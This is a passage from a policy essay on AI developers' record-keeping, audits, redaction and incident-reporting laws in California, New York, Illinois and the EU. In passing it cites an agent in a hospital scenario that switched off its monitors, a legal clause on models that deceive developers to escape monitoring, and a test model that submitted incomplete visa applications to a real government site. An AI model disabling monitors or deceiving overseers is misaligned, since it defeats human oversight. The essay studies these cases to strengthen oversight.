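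A single organisation that holds both the files and the key could lose them or read them. The developer can instead split the key among five organisations so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. Suppose each has a 5% chance of having its share stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that thieves obtain at least three shares is:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%

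That compares with 5% for one organisation that holds the whole key. The holders shouldn't all use the same software, since one flaw could then expose every share. Deposits of patients' data would also need an expiry date, after which the holders destroy their shares.

### Summaries that declare what is missing

The public will usually get a summary. A cryptographic proof can confirm a particular result without revealing anything else, but it can't show why an executive accepted a risk. To learn why, the public depends on someone who has seen the evidence and on the terms under which that person may describe it.

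The terms of METR's reviews have varied. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could comment on what Anthropic had removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

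A veto is worse for readers than even heavy redaction. If a company blocks a review and the evaluators can't mention it, the public sees only the favourable reviews and has no reason to suspect that others exist. After the November redactions, readers knew that most of the best evidence was missing. The right to disclose a redaction therefore deserves more protection than the right to publish any particular figure.

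A declaration is most useful if the evaluator addresses each redaction separately, stating what kind of evidence is missing, which conclusion depends on it, and whether seeing it would make that conclusion look stronger or weaker. The last item guards against a company removing only the evidence that is unfavorable to it. METR warned that it couldn't clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so a few entries would have to stay vague.

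### A log of who read what

A developer can record the reader's name, the version and the time whenever someone opens a file in the audit trail. If a secret leaks, the company can start with the people who opened that file. The log would also help test an executive's claim to have considered the evidence before signing, which is otherwise hard to check. If Hallam never opened test report 61, the investigator would want to know what she relied on, and would also have questions if she opened it for forty seconds.

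The same log should include requests that the company refused. Anthropic could decline METR's requests one by one, and a count of refusals, with a reason for each, would show readers how much access the evaluators had. An evaluator who received 195 of 200 requested files had far more access than one who received 60.

Managers could misuse such a log to watch the people checking them. If they saw that an evaluator had opened the risk acceptance and then booked an hour with someone from the agent safety team, they could easily guess who was talking and about what. An outside organisation should therefore keep the evaluators' part of the log and release an entry to the company only when it investigates a particular leak.

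## What laws and pledges require developers to keep

Most of the access described so far depends on contracts and company policies, which a developer can renegotiate or rewrite. A law can specify which records a developer must create, how long it must keep them and who may demand them. As of December 2026, the laws on frontier AI contain detailed rules on what developers must publish, but few on what they must keep.

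### A duty to let others repeat the tests

California came close to adopting the strictest rule in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing such a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would also have had to record, as and when reasonably possible, the tests behind that assessment in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep the record for as long as the model remained available plus five years.

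In the hospital case, the developer would have had to keep a record of the February biology test until at least 2031. The record would have had to include the prompts, the settings and all 120 questions, because nobody can repeat the test without them. Relying on an account that staff pieced together in August would probably have broken the rule.

SB 1047 had other provisions that would have helped a reviewer. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted materials, and keep staff reports of violations for seven years. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly compliance statement describing the materials he or she had reviewed, so a reviewer could have asked whether the officer had read the test report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a threshold based on size and cost would miss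 smaller models that were just as dangerous.

New York revived the duty in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an archived copy of the version signed on 19 December 2025, has nearly the same wording on repeatable tests and the same retention period. Developers would have had to keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat their tests, but the act gave nobody an explicit right to see those records. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could demand a developer's safety protocol, and the act required no audit.

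Both texts also covered only the tests a developer had used in its assessment. A team that ran a test five times and relied on the best run could have argued that it had to keep only that run. The developer in the hospital case would have had to keep test report 61, on the agent that switched off monitors, only if it had used the report to judge the risk of a catastrophe.

### What New York kept

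A bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the strong version of New York's article in full and replaced it with a new article that applies from 1 January 2027. PRIA's *New York S 8828*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, dates the governor's signature to 27 March 2026. By its own terms, the December version took effect 90 days after it became law, or around 19 March, so the duty to keep repeatable test records was in force for about a week at most.

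The amended act still requires developers to publish a safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework, and to report incidents within 72 hours. It dropped the duty on test records, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the duty to keep every dated revision of the plan. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, rather than the attorney general, will receive developers' reports.

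The new version is stronger in some ways. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, explain each redaction, and send the office a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts. The office can also make rules, which PRIA says could require follow-up reports after an incident.

### The five-year rule in three states

The amendments aligned New York's law with California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework, and to publish a report on risk assessments with each new model. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in these documents but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The amended RAISE Act and the new Illinois law have the same retention rule,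 which makes it the main record-keeping duty in American frontier AI law.

The rule covers very little of an audit trail. Suppose a draft of the March report stated that the agent switched off the monitor in 0.3% of tests. If the developer blacked out that figure in the published report, it would have to keep the figure. But if an editor replaced "0.3%" with "rarely" before publication, the developer could argue that it had redacted nothing. The rule doesn't cover the 2,000 transcripts behind the figure in either case, because they were never part of the published document.

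The five-year period can also be much shorter than the one in SB 1047. If a model stayed in service for four years, SB 1047 would have required the developer to keep its test records for nine years. Under the current laws, a developer could discard the original of a redacted report five years after writing it, even if customers still used the model.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

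Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in early July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden point out that it goes further than California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its provisions on audits and frameworks on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

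The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enrolled bill the governor signed, describes how the audit would work. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can forbid copying, restrict notes and require the auditor to read the files on the developer's premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, apart from a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

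The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and state what kind of information the auditor reviewed. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and publish a redacted copy within 30 days. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the enrolled bill sets requirements for audit access, reporting, retention and publication.

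Under the engrossed text, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general can also request the report, but the developer may redact their copies too. The auditor could therefore see evidence withheld from the state officials who rely on her.

An auditor can examine only the records that exist. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model for biological risk but doesn't mention keeping transcripts. In 2028 the auditor might find a one-page summary of each test with no supporting records, and could still conclude that the developer had followed its framework. A careful auditor would describe the missing evidence as a weakness in internal controls, which is probably the most useful thing she can do about it under the law.

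The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists them as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. A thorough audit could cost more than the first fine, but a developer that openly refused one would also have to explain the refusal to customers and investors.

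On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. As CIO Dive describes them, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

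The two laws could still influence what developers keep, because auditors who have to justify their findings will ask for evidence. A California Senate analysis of what appears to be the 2025 version of AB 1405 lists what an audit report contains, including "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis" of the results. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission publish audit standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. If a standard required auditors to trace a sample of test results back to the transcripts, developers would have a practical reason to save the transcripts.

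### Ten years in Europe

The European Union has the longest retention period. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies whose models pose systemic risk agree to document each model's architecture, evaluations and their results, and safeguards, and to keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They also agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a record of decisions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

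Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies whether or not a company signs. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, acting for the European Commission, has been able to demand the documentation the act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can also evaluate models. A company that refuses a request, or supplies incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

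The table compares the rules for large developers as of 5 December 2026. The access and retention details in the Illinois row come from the engrossed text.

| Rule | Status | Records that must exist | How long | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Repeatable tests, safety protocol, audit report, staff reports | Model's availability plus 5 years; staff reports 7 years | Auditor: whatever the audit needs. Attorney general: protocol and audit report |
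| New York RAISE, December 2025 | Replaced in March 2026 | Repeatable tests, safety protocol | Deployment plus 5 years | Attorney general and homeland security: protocol only |
| California SB 53 | In force | Framework, model reports, originals of redacted material | 5 years for redacted material | No special right to originals; the state receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks |
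| New York RAISE, amended | Applies from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | 5 years for redacted material | As in SB 53, though the new office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Applies from January 2027; audits from 2028 | As in SB 53, plus audit report | 5 years for redacted material; audit report for deployment plus 5 | Auditor: materials reasonably necessary. State: redacted audit report |
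| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Architecture, evaluations, safeguards, key decisions, incident files | 10 years for model documentation; 5 for incidents | AI Office |

State attorneys general also have general powers to subpoena documents when they investigate a suspected violation. They can use these powers to obtain a transcript that no AI law requires the company to keep, if the company still has it.

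### What remains after an incident report

Christopher LaRoche writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that three US states require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

The amended RAISE Act requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The Illinois text is almost identical. Neither requires developers to preserve the transcripts, access logs or checkpoint involved. A developer could file a brief, accurate report within 72 hours and let its ordinary deletion schedule remove those records a month later.

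Developers wouldn't have to write even those three sentences about many incidents. Apart from deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have had to qualify under the deception clause. The hospital case might count as a loss of control causing bodily injury, but the laws don't define "loss of control", and a developer could reply that the agent had permission to stop programs and that nobody had lost control of it.

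Other rules fill part of the gap LaRoche describes. An American company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for failing to. This duty helps only if the company expects the lawsuit before it deletes the evidence.

The frameworks can also commit developers to keeping logs. Each must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents, and the developer has to follow what it wrote. If a developer promised in its framework to save all logs for five years after an incident, breaking that promise would violate the law. But no state requires the promise, and a developer can later remove it if it publishes the change and the reason for it within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Officials could narrow LaRoche's gap without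 a new law by insisting that frameworks state a retention period.

Reviving SB 1047 would not close the gap, because its record-keeping duty concerned tests run before a model was used. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be reliably traced to the model. That would have been difficult without logs, but the bill set no period for keeping them.

The European code comes closer to what LaRoche wants. Its signatories agree to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, though the duty still depends on someone recognising the incident. LawAI notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, and that the AI Act lets European regulators share such information with their American counterparts. An official in Illinois might therefore learn more from European regulators than from a report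 filed under Illinois law.

After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents" and for more visibility into internal use. The power to investigate would help most if developers also had a duty to preserve their logs, because without logs an investigator would have only interviews to work with.

### Models below the threshold

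All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Legislators chose the figure as a rough sign of a powerful model, but it may already be unreliable. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computation than this to train.

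Kaplan's statement and the laws may not count the same computation. Amended RAISE and the Illinois text include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pre-training and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning, then another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for an update six months later:

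7 × 10<sup>25</sup> + 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> + 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> = 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>

The model starts below the threshold and crosses it with the update. Counting only pre-training would put it 30% below the threshold. In ordinary usage, training includes reinforcement learning, so Kaplan's count is probably close to the legal one. To confirm that, an outsider would need the total compute for each model, broken down by stage and including the compute used to train any earlier model it was built on. This is another reason for an audit trail to link each checkpoint to its parent.

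If the counts do match, Anthropic remains covered as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold. It would still need a framework and have to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to frontier models. If the hospital's agent ran on a model trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the developer wouldn't have to report the incident. The Illinois text encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but expressly doesn't require it.

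The December version of RAISE also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, if the smaller model cost more than $5 million in computing. The amended definition drops this provision. A developer could therefore train a very large model for internal use and sell a smaller one distilled from it, which might fall outside the rules even if it was nearly as capable.

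The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its count includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A model trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be covered in the EU but exempt in Illinois. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

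Lowering the American threshold would help for a while, but efficiency gains would make it outdated again. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its threshold every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 for only having an agency report on what may have become outdated. For record-keeping, it would be simpler to apply the duty to every model above some modest size that a covered company trains. The company already has the logging software, and keeping a test record costs about the same for models above and below the threshold.

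### Federal plans and the White House accord

Congress may replace the state rules before most of them take effect. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover nearly every state duty in the table. The sponsor's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the laws the Act would displace. General law, including the courts' rules on preserving evidence, would still apply.

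The post's main objection is that the bill doesn't tie its override of state law to its transparency duties. Opponents could challenge those duties in court, perhaps as forced speech. If a judge struck down only the federal duties, states would still be barred from regulating, and no federal rule would take their place. According to the post, one added sentence would fix this.

The act had not passed by late November, when Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts. Supporters of a single national law say that complying with several state laws is a burden. Levi and colleagues describe the three laws as an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them substantially harmonised and a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits the texts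 better, since much of their wording is identical.

Under the Illinois text, a developer can follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least equivalent on incidents and audits. New York allows something similar for incident reports. Congress could therefore reduce duplication, without overriding state rules, by passing a rule that meets those conditions.

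In the meantime, the White House has relied on less formal means. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic reported that a model under test had submitted incomplete visa applications to a real government website. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

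The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 have closer deadlines, in December 2026 and January 2027, to act on their pledges about outside auditors, internal controls and board review.

To check that a company met the deadlines, an outsider would want the signed contract with the auditor, including its terms on access; a dated list of the controls, naming who tests each one; and the full minutes of the board's review. A press release in January won't be enough. A company that had done the work could produce all of these documents in a few days. No regulator can fine a company merely for breaking a voluntary pledge, but the company could face claims from investors or consumers if it publicly and falsely said it had kept one.

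### The case for light rules

The laws are light partly by design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for AEI, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can update prescriptive rules. If a 2024 law had listed required tests, it might have left out tests for the agents that caused most of the trouble in 2026. Under the current approach, companies choose their methods and the state holds them to what they promised.

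This is a good argument against prescribing tests, but a weaker one against requiring records of them. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act let the developer choose its testing procedure and required it to write down what it did. LawAI makes a similar point about safeguards, which both laws let companies choose. The computing threshold is the most outdated part of these laws. A duty to save prompts, results and transcripts would have worked for the multiple-choice tests of 2024, and it works for tests of agents now.

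Trade secrets are a more serious concern. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns that the California and New York measures would drive innovation elsewhere, though it acknowledges that both let developers redact trade secrets. A duty to keep private records leads to disclosure only when someone demands to see them, and the Illinois limits on notes and copies are a sensible response to that risk. A complete archive of test transcripts would still attract thieves, and a longer retention period gives them more time to steal it. Hazardous biology answers might need stronger protection than the rest of the archive, or earlier deletion once an auditor has checked them.

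Most of the cost is for people, since storage is cheap. Suppose a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold employs ten people at $400,000 each to maintain the records and deal with auditors, and pays $3 million for a yearly audit. It would spend $7 million, or 1.4% of revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue could spend five times as much and stay under 0.2%. These invented figures leave out the time engineers spend answering questions, which might well cost more than the auditor. Smaller companies avoid most of these costs because the heaviest duties apply only above the revenue threshold.

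A company's strongest reason to resist keeping records is that opponents can use them against it in court. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper on product liability by Michael Celone and five co-authors. They argue that this risk leads companies to produce too little analysis of why their systems fail, which leaves engineers with less to learn from and directors without the incident data they need to oversee the company.

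This suggests that a badly designed retention rule could make matters worse. If the law requires a company to keep only what it has chosen to write, its lawyers' safest course is to have staff write less. The American rule on redacted documents has this weakness. A duty to create a particular record, as in SB 1047, removes that choice and applies equally to every covered competitor. Although such a duty can't force an engineer to explain a failure candidly, it can require the version number, the test results and the transcript, from which someone else could work out the explanation.

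The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give companies another reason to produce records. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves it was safe. The presumption applies only to evidence a company has and withholds, so a company that never made the record could still be better off than one that did.
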